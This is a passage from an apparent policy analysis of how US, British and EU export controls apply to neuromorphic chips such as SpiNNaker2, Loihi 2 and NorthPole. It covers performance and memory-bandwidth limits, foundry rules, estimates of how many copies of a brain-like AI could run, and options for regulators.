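5.84 × 8 ≈ 47

If each of the 152 ordinary processor cores performs one 32-bit MAC per clock cycle, they add about 3 more. The total is still about a hundredth of 4,800. The density test does not apply, because the chip uses flat transistors from a 22-nanometre process, which makes its applicable area zero. If its full 102 mm² counted, the density would be about 0.5, less than a third of the lowest limit.

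A larger version of the same chip would not come close to a TPP of 4,800 either, because it would have to cover about 10,500 mm² and standard equipment can print a chip of at most about 860 mm². If a newer manufacturing process let SpiNNcloud fit ten times as much arithmetic into each square millimetre, a chip of the maximum size would have a TPP of about 4,000 and would fall under 3A090.b if the company sold it for data centres. SpiNNcloud's plan to build a successor for generative AI makes such a chip more likely, since generative AI needs a lot of dense arithmetic.

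Loihi 2 is harder to classify because it is unclear which of its operations count as multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). BIS defines a MAC as D = A × B + C, which is the calculation Loihi 2 performs for each graded spike. An ordinary spike requires no multiplication, so a chip can just add the weight.

On a strict reading, adding a weight is not a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), so a chip that can process only ordinary spikes has a total processing performance (TPP) of zero, no matter how fast it is. On a broader reading, the addition is a MAC in which one of the multiplied inputs is 1. The broader reading has some logic, since a GPU simulating the same network would perform a full MAC to get the same result. But the definition refers to the inputs of a multiplication, and a chip without multipliers doesn't perform one.

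The answer makes no practical difference for Loihi 2. Its circuits can process graded spikes, so they count at their theoretical peak even if a particular program never uses them. Intel puts the speed of Hala Point, its system of 1,152 chips, at 380 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations a second. This comes to 0.33 trillion per chip:

2 × 0.33 × 8 ≈ 5

If the chip could process 32-bit spikes at the same rate, its TPP would be 21. Intel also advertises 20 quadrillion operations a second for the whole system on conventional neural networks, which gives a TPP of about 140 per chip, although that speed appears to depend on sparsity. Even 140 is less than a tenth of the lowest limit in 3A090.

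The definition could matter more for future chips. SpikingBrain2.0 and the language model that ran on Loihi 2 both let a chip add instead of multiply. A large chip built for such models could omit multipliers. Under the strict reading of the definition, it would have a TPP of zero even while running a useful language model.

It is also unclear whether 3A090 covers analogue chips. An analogue chip may do a great deal of arithmetic, but the entry requires a digital processing unit. The entry also lists in-memory processors, many of which are partly analogue, so it might or might not cover a chip that combines analogue arithmetic with digital control circuits.

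### Chips closer to the limits

IBM's NorthPole falls outside 3A090 but is close to the boundary. It performs 200 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,600. A chip with that TPP falls under 3A090 only if its density is at least 3.2. NorthPole's density is 2.0, because IBM gives its area as about 800 mm² and makes it on a process with non-planar transistors. If IBM made the same chip run 50 per cent faster, its TPP would be 2,400 and its density 3.0, and it would fall under 3A090.b.

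The RTX 4090, the card on which Byrnes thought a human-level AI could probably run, is over the main limit. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, or about 661 trillion without it, which gives a TPP of 5,285, more than 110 times SpiNNaker2's. The exemption for chips outside data centres does not apply above a TPP of 4,800, but exporters of a gaming card may be able to use a licence exception instead of applying for a licence.

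Some chips that keep memory beside their processors also exceed the limits. Groq's accelerator uses no HBM, but its 820 trillion 8-bit operations a second give it a TPP of 6,560. The US rules also cover both 1,472-core versions of Graphcore's IPU, the fastest chip on the cortical simulation benchmark. Graphcore rates the older version at 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which puts it under 3A090.b, and the newer one at 350 trillion, which puts it under 3A090.a.

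| Chip | Peak dense speed | TPP | Density | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 0.66 trillion, 8-bit | 5 | 0.2 | no |
| SpiNNaker2 | 5.84 trillion, 8-bit | 47 | does not apply | no |
| NorthPole | 200 trillion, 8-bit | 1,600 | 2.0 | no |
| Graphcore IPU (older version) | 250 trillion, 16-bit | 4,000 | 4.9 | yes, paragraph b |
| RTX 4090 | 661 trillion, 8-bit | 5,285 | 8.7 | yes, paragraph a |
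| Groq | 820 trillion, 8-bit | 6,560 | 9.0 | yes, paragraph a |

Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 fall outside the rule because they use little of their area for dense arithmetic. Placing memory beside the processors does not by itself put a chip outside the rule. If a neuromorphic chip added large matrix units to compete with GPUs on mainstream AI, it would come closer to the rule's limits.

### Thousands of chips in one machine

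The Dresden machine has about 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips with a combined TPP of 1.6 million. That is 340 times the limit of 4,800, but no single chip comes close to the limit. ECCN 4A090, the matching entry for computers, applies if any one chip in the machine reaches the limits in 3A090. It sets no limit on combined TPP, so a machine made only of chips below those limits can grow to any size without falling under the entry.

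By BIS's measure, the Dresden machine, with a TPP of 1.6 million, is equivalent to a small AI cluster. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so roughly 100 of them, in 13 standard servers, would equal the whole machine.

The machine equals about 310 RTX 4090s by TPP but about 18,000 by synaptic events, assuming each SpiNNaker2 chip runs at its peak rate and each card at its rate on the cortical benchmark. The larger figure overstates SpiNNaker2's advantage because the benchmark is too small to use the card's full capacity. The best figure for a brain-like AI is probably between the two, depending on how sparse the algorithm is.

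Other US rules do add up the performance of a whole machine, but they count only high-precision arithmetic. ECCN 4A003 covers digital computers with an adjusted peak performance of more than 70 trillion operations a second:

adjusted peak performance = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + …

*R* is the rate at which each processor adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits, and *W* is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which uses the same measure, sets *R* at zero for processors that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Loihi 2 calculates with whole numbers, and SpiNNaker2 handles floating-point numbers of at most 32 bits, so any number of these chips would score zero.

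BIS also restricts exports of many products, listed or not, for use in supercomputers in China and certain other countries. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit floating-point operations a second within about 1,200 cubic metres. If each core in the Dresden machine performed one 32-bit operation per clock cycle, the machine would perform 1.6 quadrillion a second, less than 1 per cent of the 32-bit limit. Its matrix units could perform about 200 quadrillion operations a second, but only on 8-bit numbers, which do not count towards either limit.

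Some parts of such a machine could still need a licence. ECCN 4A003 also covers equipment for linking computers at more than 2 billion bytes a second per link, but not connections inside a machine. ECCN 4A994 covers certain boards that can work together in groups of 16 or more processors, and SpiNNaker2 boards may well fit that description. But 4A994 carries only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

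### "Neural computers" and "neural network integrated circuits"

Two older entries do not depend on speed. One of them, ECCN 4A004, covers neural computers and components specially designed for them. It is in force in the United States. The British list has the same entry, marked as coming from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls.

The US text defines neural computers as devices built or adapted to imitate one or more neurons. It narrows this to devices distinguished by their hardware's ability to change the "weights and numbers of the interconnections" between many computing components, based on previous data.

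Loihi 2 fits most of this description. Intel designed it to imitate neurons, and it has dedicated support for rules that change weights based on earlier spikes. The main doubt is over the word "numbers", which may require the hardware to create and remove connections as well as adjust their weights. If so, it is unclear whether setting a weight to zero is enough. The entry also covers specially designed components, and the definition refers to devices, so Loihi 2 is probably not excluded for being a chip rather than a computer.

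SpiNNaker2 imitates neurons, but it is a weaker candidate because its learning runs as ordinary software on general-purpose cores. If that counted as a hardware capability, the definition would cover nearly every computer, including a GPU or laptop running the same program. NorthPole is weaker still, since IBM designed it to run networks whose weights do not change. An analogue chip that learned by altering its own components would fit the definition best, even if it had no digital processing unit and so fell outside 3A090.

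The US controls neural computers for national security reasons under NS Column 2. An exporter needs a licence to send one to China, but not to close allies such as Germany or Japan. These controls are lighter than those on advanced GPUs because they lack the presumption of denial that BIS adopted for AI chips in 2023. If a neural computer also contains a chip that reaches the limits in 3A090, the stricter rules for AI chips apply to it as well.

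Exporters normally classify their own products, but they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a formal decision. When commenters asked for more licensing data, BIS explained that the law generally requires it to keep companies' business information confidential. Outsiders therefore often cannot find out whether a maker treats its chip as a neural computer unless the maker publishes the classification.

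The other old entry, 3A001.a.9, covers "neural network integrated circuits". It is now empty and marked as reserved in the American list, but was still in force in the British list of December 2025, which does not define the term or set a minimum speed. Read literally, the British entry covers Loihi 2 and probably SpiNNaker2, since both are chips for running neural networks. It would also cover the neural accelerators in many modern phones, which may be why such a broad entry is hard to apply.

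Britain has its own version of the US rule for faster chips, which covers those with a TPP of 6,000 or more and has no density test. The Groq accelerator is over this limit, but the RTX 4090 and both versions of the IPU are under it. A mistake in the British notes makes the limit less certain. Their example of a chip that reaches 6,000 is one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but the formula gives such a chip a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 4090 performs 330 trillion, so it would be over the limit if the example were used instead of the formula.

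EU rules matter more for SpiNNaker2, because SpiNNcloud is based in Dresden. The EU list has long included both old neural entries. Exporters need a licence to send listed products to any country outside the EU, though a general authorisation covers many exports to close allies. American law applies to some foreign-made chips, but mainly those that meet limits such as those in 3A090. A German company selling SpiNNaker2 machines to Asia therefore has more reason to worry about the EU's definition of a neural computer than about TPP.

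### How large is the gap?

No neuromorphic chip considered here reaches the limits in 3A090, and the US rules on computers and supercomputers don't cover systems that combine thousands of them either. But few of the chips are entirely uncontrolled. Selling Loihi 2 to China requires a US licence if the chip counts as a neural computer. If SpiNNaker2 doesn't count as one, it probably still falls under ECCN 3A991, which covers microprocessors and microcontrollers with clock speeds above 25 MHz. The restrictions under 3A991, like those under 4A994, apply mainly to sales to a few countries, although a separate rule adds requirements for some military uses of faster processors.

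| Chip | US limits on AI chips | US "neural computer" | British "neural network integrated circuit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | below | probably | yes, read literally |
| SpiNNaker2 | below | doubtful | probably |
| NorthPole | just outside | no | yes, read literally |
| Analogue chip that learns | unclear | probably | probably |

The claim that export controls don't cover neuromorphic chips is therefore right about the rules for AI chips but too broad as a description of export law. The gap also has limited practical importance for now, because even a compressed brain's worth of knowledge would take thousands of Loihi 2 chips. SpiNNaker2 with external memory would need far fewer chips, so it is the more important case, and the neural-computer entry also fits it less well.

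BIS can act without a new definition by writing to a company and requiring a licence for a particular product. It did this in April 2025 with Nvidia's H20, a GPU below the limits in 3A090. This would work for Intel but less easily for a European or Chinese maker. China has already built Darwin Monkey from its own chips, and US export rules cannot stop it from buying chips made at home.

### Ways to redefine the limits

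The most direct fix would be to count synaptic events. Regulators would first have to decide whether to use theoretical peaks, as TPP does, or measured speeds. Any circuit that can perform a MAC can in theory process a synaptic event, so an ordinary GPU's theoretical peak would be far higher than a neuromorphic chip's. Loihi 2 performs about 0.33 trillion synaptic operations a second by Intel's figure, while the neural accelerator in a recent phone can perform well over ten trillion MACs a second. A limit low enough to cover Loihi 2 would also cover the phone.

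Measured speeds would avoid this problem, because they would show how badly some chips handle scattered work. But they would still produce many false positives. On the cortical benchmark, two ordinary CPU servers processed about 1.8 billion events a second, the same as the peak of one SpiNNaker2 chip. Software also affects measured speed, as it did with the original SpiNNaker, so an update could put a product over the limit after its maker had exported it.

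Another option is to limit the combined TPP of a machine. This would cover the Dresden machine directly, but a limit of 1.6 million would also cover a cluster of nearly 900 RTX 4070s. 3A090 exempts these gaming cards, which have a TPP of about 1,860 each, and a film studio or university might own that many. Regulators would also have to define what counts as a single machine. The rule for adjusted peak performance counts processors together if they share memory and leaves out those linked only by a local network. Neuromorphic chips share little or no memory and exchange spikes as packets, so they need a different test. A limit on machines would also not apply to separate chips or boards, which a buyer could assemble later.

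A functional test would cover chips with brain-like abilities, such as changing their own weights as they run. The neural-computer entry already works this way, but its weakness is that it ignores size, so the same chip would need a licence whether a buyer wanted one for a classroom or thousands for a supercomputer. Such a rule could also cover hearing aids and robots that adapt to their users.

Regulators could reduce these false positives by adding a minimum size, for instance a trillion adjustable synapses in one machine. Hala Point, with a maximum of 128 billion, would be exempt. The Dresden machine could exceed the limit once its software can use the chips' external memory, but only if learning in software counts. Counting it would mean that an ordinary server with 1,000 GB of memory could also qualify, since it could store and adjust a trillion one-byte weights. Excluding it would leave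 out SpiNNaker2, the chip that is most important to cover. This difficulty arises because SpiNNaker2 is partly a neuromorphic chip and partly a collection of ordinary processors.

All these limits would also be hard to set at the right level. When BIS chose 4,800 in 2022, it could look at the A100, a GPU with a TPP of 4,992 that many companies were using to train large models. No neuromorphic chip has trained a comparable AI, so nobody knows how many synaptic events or adjustable synapses would be dangerous.

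Waiting to impose controls also has risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules quickly because it may publish a rule before inviting comments, as it did in 2022. But it argued that delaying that rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Early controls have drawbacks too. In the same document, BIS responded to complaints that its rules were already too complex and that foreign suppliers would replace American ones.

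The risk of stockpiling is small while makers produce neuromorphic chips only in research quantities, but it would grow if one of them began mass production. Meanwhile, without setting any new limit, BIS could clarify whether adding a weight when a spike arrives counts as a MAC and whether a chip that learns in software can be a neural computer. This would help makers know whether the controls cover their chips, and would show how much of the apparent gap in coverage is real.

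## Memory bandwidth and manufacturing as chokepoints

A chip that the controls don't cover directly can still be hard to obtain if it needs controlled memory or can be made only in factories with controlled equipment. Advanced GPUs depend on both. Neuromorphic chips mostly use ordinary memory or none, and several come from older factories, so these controls restrict them much less.

### The control on high-bandwidth memory

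The United States began to control HBM in December 2024 with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS explained that HBM provides the capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need, and that such models could help with weapons design, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The control is paragraph 3A090.c, and it rests on one measure:

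memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

Exporters need a licence to send HBM with a density above 2 to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), this applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard.

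Each of the five memory stacks on an H100 delivers about 660 GB a second and covers roughly 110 mm², a density of 6 GB a second per mm². The ordinary memory that SpiNNaker2 uses is far below the limit. One of the chip's links can carry 3.2 GB a second, so a memory package at that speed would need a licence only if it were smaller than 1.6 mm², and real packages are around a hundred times larger. Loihi 2 has no external memory.

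The control also exempts HBM that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, provided that processing is the package's main function. Most such packages are AI chips, which usually exceed the performance limits in 3A090 anyway. But a brain-like algorithm with little arithmetic and heavy memory traffic would run well on a chip with several stacks of HBM and few multipliers. Under the current text, that chip would fall outside the memory control because its main function is processing, and outside the performance limits because its TPP (the US measure of dense arithmetic) is low. Some FPGAs already combine HBM with modest arithmetic, though older export entries cover many of the large ones.

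### Bandwidth limits for chips sold to China

In January 2026 BIS began to use memory bandwidth in its rules for processors as well. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second, while the newer B200 exceeds the limit at about 8,000.

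The exporter also has to meet a long list of conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers need.
- Shipments to China and Macau make up no more than half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, measured by combined TPP.
- The chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer screens its customers and reports remote users in eight countries, including China and Russia.
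- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if the chips come from another country or the buyer is a Chinese-owned company outside China.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, changed other parts of the system. It formally removes the worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had never enforced, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence. It also deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Until then, US controls did not stop foreign data centres from renting chips to them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*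 (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list the January policy among the changes, so the limits of 21,000 and 6,500 appear to stand.

Memory bandwidth is a better guide than TPP to what a brain-like learner needs, because a learner with a single stream of experience spends most of its time reading weights. But the January rule counts only DRAM bandwidth, and for each chip separately. SpiNNaker2's two DRAM links together carry 6.4 GB a second, a thousandth of the limit. Under the rule, Loihi 2 and Groq's accelerator both have a bandwidth of zero, although Groq advertises an on-chip memory bandwidth of 80,000 GB a second.

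The limit only affects how BIS treats chips that already need a licence under 3A090. SpiNNaker2 does not need one, so making its memory a thousand times faster would not change how BIS treats it.

The bandwidth adds up in a large machine. If every chip in the Dresden machine had both links in use, the total would be:

35,000 chips × 6.4 GB per second = 224,000 GB per second, or 224 TB per second

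That is 34 times the limit for one chip and more than twice the 100 TB a second that Cannell's method requires for a brain-sized network. Still, 28 B200s have the same bandwidth and fit into four servers. The machine's SRAM holds only about 700 GB but is much faster. If each core reads one 32-bit number per clock cycle, the SRAM delivers about 6,400 TB a second, as much as the HBM of 800 B200s, and none of this counts as DRAM bandwidth.

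Unlike BIS's older limits on AI chips, the November rule counts the combined performance of whole installations. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million, including access through linked sites. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 333 of them. But Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers only chips and computers that already meet the performance limits. The operator of a data centre full of SpiNNaker2 chips could therefore rent them to anyone in China. Even if these chips counted, it would take about 255,000 of them, at 47 TPP each, to reach the threshold.

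### Which factories could make the chips

GlobalFoundries makes SpiNNaker2 on a 22-nanometre process with flat transistors, a technology more than a decade old. Intel makes Loihi 2 on a pre-production version of Intel 4, one of its first processes to use extreme ultraviolet lithography. No company may sell that equipment to China. American rules treat a processor factory as advanced if it makes chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that rise above the surface, so their main threshold falls between these two chips.

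The line matters for equipment and for orders from foreign factories. The December 2024 rule restricts machines and components used to make advanced chips, including some that foreign companies make with American technology. These controls would apply to a Chinese company that wanted to copy Loihi 2, but mostly not to one copying SpiNNaker2. The main exception would be an organisation on the Entity List, which exporters may not supply without a licence. BIS added 140 organisations to the list in December 2024, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

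Since 2025, factories that make advanced processors for other companies have had to presume that a chip is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. They can rebut the presumption with a data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved. Alternatively, the factory or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

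This happens to be the American limit that suits neuromorphic chips best. An ordinary SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so a limit on transistors is also a limit on SRAM:

30 billion transistors ÷ 6 per bit ÷ 8 bits per byte = 625 MB

Loihi 2 has 2.3 billion transistors by Intel's count, and about two-thirds of them are in its 31 MB of memory. The chip is far below the limit, but a much larger one of the same kind would reach it even if it did no dense arithmetic.

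The November rule closes some of these routes for designers based in countries where AI chips need a licence, or whose parent companies are based there. Lee (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies elsewhere. A foreign factory may now have to presume that a Chinese designer's small neuromorphic chip is a data-centre AI chip, although its TPP is tiny. The designer could avoid this presumption by moving to a 22-nanometre process.

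A chip made on an older process needs more area, mainly because its SRAM takes up more space. SpiNNaker2, which uses an older process than Loihi 2, has about 0.2 MB of SRAM per square millimetre of chip, compared with about 1 MB for Loihi 2. Part of this fivefold difference arises because SpiNNaker2 also has to fit in 152 general-purpose processors. Ordinary DRAM stores more than 20 MB per square millimetre. The extra area needed on an older process is no longer growing quickly, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's SRAM cells are about the same size on its 3-nanometre process as on its 5-nanometre one.

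A standard wafer has room for about 600 SpiNNaker2 chips. If 500 of them work, the orders would be as follows.

| Order | SpiNNaker2 chips | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB of weights in SRAM | 5,000 | 10 |
| 100 TB of weights, with 8 GB of external memory per chip | 12,500 | 25 |
| A second Dresden machine | 35,000 | 70 |
| 100 TB of weights in SRAM | 5 million | 10,000 |

A large 28-nanometre factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, and Chinese foundries have several such factories. The Chinese company CXMT also makes ordinary low-power DRAM. An older factory could therefore make the chips for any one of these machines in weeks of production time, and export controls would do little to prevent it.

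Equipment controls would limit a very large population of brain-like AIs, but not the first few thousand. To read 100 GB of weights 80 times a second, as one B200 can, a machine would need the DRAM links of 1,250 SpiNNaker2 chips, which take up 2.5 wafers. A million copies of an AI would therefore need 2.5 million wafers, about five years' output from a factory that processes 40,000 a month. By comparison, one advanced wafer yields enough silicon for roughly 25 B200s. Older factories could make up part of this difference with better chip designs, for instance by adding more memory links to each chip, which no US limit on small chips prevents.

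### The Chinese chip "up to 478 times faster" than a GPU

In July 2026, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a chip that seemed to show what older factories can produce. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (Cai, Tao and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, describes the chip, which rebuilds surfaces such as the folded outer layer of a patient's brain. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) compares it with Nvidia's A100 GPU.

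A neural dynamical system combines a neural network with a differential equation. Here the network determines how each point on a surface should move, and a solver moves the points one small step at a time. The solver repeatedly checks its error and adjusts the step size, because large steps make the result inaccurate and small ones take too long. A conventional computer moves data between memory and processor throughout this process.

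The chip does the search inside its memory. Its memristors store numbers as electrical conductance, which drifts after a number is written. This drift is predictable over a certain period, and Cai and colleagues use it to find the right step size, though engineers usually treat it as a defect. Other memristors in the array hold the network's weights and carry out its multiplications. The array covers 0.28 mm², and the team made the chip on a 40-nanometre process, which is older than SpiNNaker2's.

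One iteration on the neural dynamics chip takes 2.12 milliseconds. Diao (2026) reports in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* that the chip rebuilds brain surfaces 50 to 478 times faster than an A100 GPU, so the headline figure is the top of a wide range for one kind of task. Compared with specialised digital accelerators for neural dynamical systems, the chip was 4 to 36 times faster and used 12 to 25 times less power. This comparison is more informative because an adaptive solver takes many small steps that depend on each other, which leaves a large GPU mostly idle.

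None of this is evidence of general learning ability. The network's weights are loaded into the array, and the task is to fit a surface, not to learn from a stream of experience. The chip models the brain but does not use a learning method drawn from it. Peking University (2026) announced it as the first chip able to "match the functioning speed of the human brain". A step of about 2 milliseconds is short compared with the tens of milliseconds over which neural activity changes, but simple electronic devices also take short steps, so this speed does not show that the chip can learn as a brain does.

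For export controls, the chip's manufacturing process matters more than its speed. A 40-nanometre chip avoids the foundry presumption and most equipment controls, and its status under 3A090 is unclear because its arithmetic is analogue. If a brain-like algorithm needed this kind of analogue memory, Chinese laboratories would already know how to build it.

Producing neuromorphic chips in quantity would be another step. China's best-known ones come from universities. Tsinghua's Tianjic uses a 28-nanometre process, and Zhejiang University's Darwin 3 uses a 22-nanometre process. All 960 chips in Darwin Monkey, the largest Chinese system by number of neurons, would fit on a few dozen wafers at most. Companies such as SynSense sell small neuromorphic chips for cameras and sensors, and memristor research also leans towards small devices. In *Chinese scientists make brain-computer co-evolution possible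 for the first time*, Ling describes a memristor chip that decodes brain signals and could eventually go into wearable equipment. China could thus mass-produce neuromorphic chips without much help from abroad, but nobody there has had a reason to yet.

### How many copies could run

Brain-like learning might let an AI learn from about as much experience as a person has, which would make training cheap. A small group could then train an AI without a large cluster, and limits on training would not stop the group. Governments could still try to limit how many copies run at once, because that number depends on the supply of suitable chips.

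The table applies the estimates from Byrnes and Cannell to three sets of hardware, on the assumption that every copy keeps learning and therefore needs its own weights. Memory bandwidth is the limit in the first two rows, and memory capacity is the limit in the last.

| Each copy needs | One million B200s | 333 B200s (the November threshold) | Dresden machine, with 8 GB of external memory per chip |
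|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB, read 100 times a second | 8 million copies | 2,700 | 220 |
| 100 GB, read 80 times a second | 1 million | 333 | 28 |
| 100 TB, read only where spikes arrive | 1,800 | none | 2 at most |

If GPUs are good enough, the chips that already exist are the main problem. Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre GPUs, and gaming cards are even more widespread. Export controls affect new sales, not chips that buyers already own, so regulators would have to watch how owners use them. The whole Dresden machine would add no more copies than a few servers of B200s, so a rule on neuromorphic chips would achieve almost nothing. The November rule would do more, because it limits how much GPU capacity a Chinese company can rent from one data centre. But by Byrnes's estimates, a company could stay below the rule's threshold and still run hundreds or thousands of copies.

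Frozen copies would make the problem worse. They can share one reading of the weights, so a single B200 could serve far more than eight.

If brain-like AI needs special chips, governments would initially find it much easier to regulate. Intel makes Loihi 2 only for research and knows which laboratories have it. SpiNNaker2 comes from one company in Dresden and is made by one American manufacturer, GlobalFoundries. Officials could find nearly every large system by asking a handful of organisations, and a rule made now would not have to deal with millions of chips already in use. This advantage could disappear quickly, because the designs already exist and a factory usually needs only a few months to turn an order into finished wafers.

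Under Cannell's larger estimate of 100 TB of memory per copy, a million B200s could run only 1,800 copies. GPUs would then be good enough for the first brain-like AIs but too scarce for a large population. Chips with cheaper memory would be valuable in that case, and limits on such chips could slow the population's growth.

### Electricity use as a way to find them

Large GPU data centres are easy to notice because they use so much electricity. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt, so 10,000 copies of an AI that each need a whole B200 would draw 10 megawatts before cooling. If a neuromorphic chip could run each copy on 20 watts, as the brain does, all 10,000 would draw only 200 kilowatts. That is about as much as a large office building uses, so an electricity company would see nothing unusual.

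Reading 100 GB of weights 80 times a second would take 1,250 of today's SpiNNaker2 chips. Each chip draws 1.25 watts on a standard test program, and at that rate they would use about 1.6 kilowatts together, more than the B200. Keeping the weights in SRAM would take 5,000 chips, which would draw about 1.2 kilowatts even in sleep mode. SpiNNaker2 would keep its energy advantage at this size only if the algorithm read a small fraction of its weights at each step.

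A low-power chip would also matter less to small groups than to large ones. If Byrnes is right, one copy can already run on a gaming PC, and nobody could identify that PC by its electricity use.

### What researchers on compute governance propose

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI chips make a good target for regulation because officials can find, withhold and count them, and because very few companies can make them. Neuromorphic chips fit this description only in part. Few companies make them today, but many factories could, and there is no agreed unit for counting them.

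Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register of AI chips, in which makers and resellers record who owns each one. A register would be easy to start for neuromorphic chips because there are so few, and it would not require officials to decide in advance how many synaptic events are dangerous. But it would depend on Chinese makers taking part, and they have little reason to.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training, so that inspectors can check whether a developer has reported its training honestly. The method is meant for large training runs on many specialised chips, and it would be harder to use on a brain-like AI. The AI's weights would change all the time, and inspectors would need its stream of experience to reproduce the changes. Its entire training might also be too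 small to attract an inspection.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that cheaper training also helps the organisations with the most chips. These organisations will usually discover a new ability first and can run it on the largest scale, which gives governments some time to prepare before others catch up. That argument is weaker if the breakthrough is an algorithm that needs unusual hardware, because the organisation with the most GPUs might not be the first to get it working.

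The most common objection to early controls is that they would burden research. Neuromorphic computing is a small field in which universities share chips across borders, and nobody has shown that its products are dangerous. BIS estimates that a licence application takes about half an hour to fill in, but that excludes the work needed to prepare it. Testing every shipment in a laboratory and checking every remote user would be a serious expense for a university or a start-up such as SpiNNcloud, though a minor one for Nvidia. If BIS applied the January conditions to neuromorphic chips, the cap on sales to China would be a further obstacle. A maker that had sold 1,000 chips in the United States could send only 500 to China.

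The other difficulty is low-power devices such as hearing aids, cameras and small robots. These are the most promising uses for neuromorphic chips, and requiring a licence for each model would discourage sales without making anyone safer. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules. Regulators could cover only neuromorphic chips that can be linked into a large machine, since a hearing-aid chip doesn't need those links. SpiNNaker2, for example, has six links to neighbouring chips, and its packets carry a 16-bit chip address, enough for 65,536 chips. This is consistent with the maximum of 10 million cores that Scholze and colleagues give for a SpiNNaker2 system.

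A limit on linking chips would still restrict some university machines, and a buyer could get around it by connecting small chips through ordinary network equipment, though more slowly. To reduce the burden, regulators could for now only ask makers to report large orders. They could then require licences once a neuromorphic system learns something that otherwise takes a large number of GPUs. BIS can issue a rule without advance notice, so the delay would come mostly from recognising that a system had done this.
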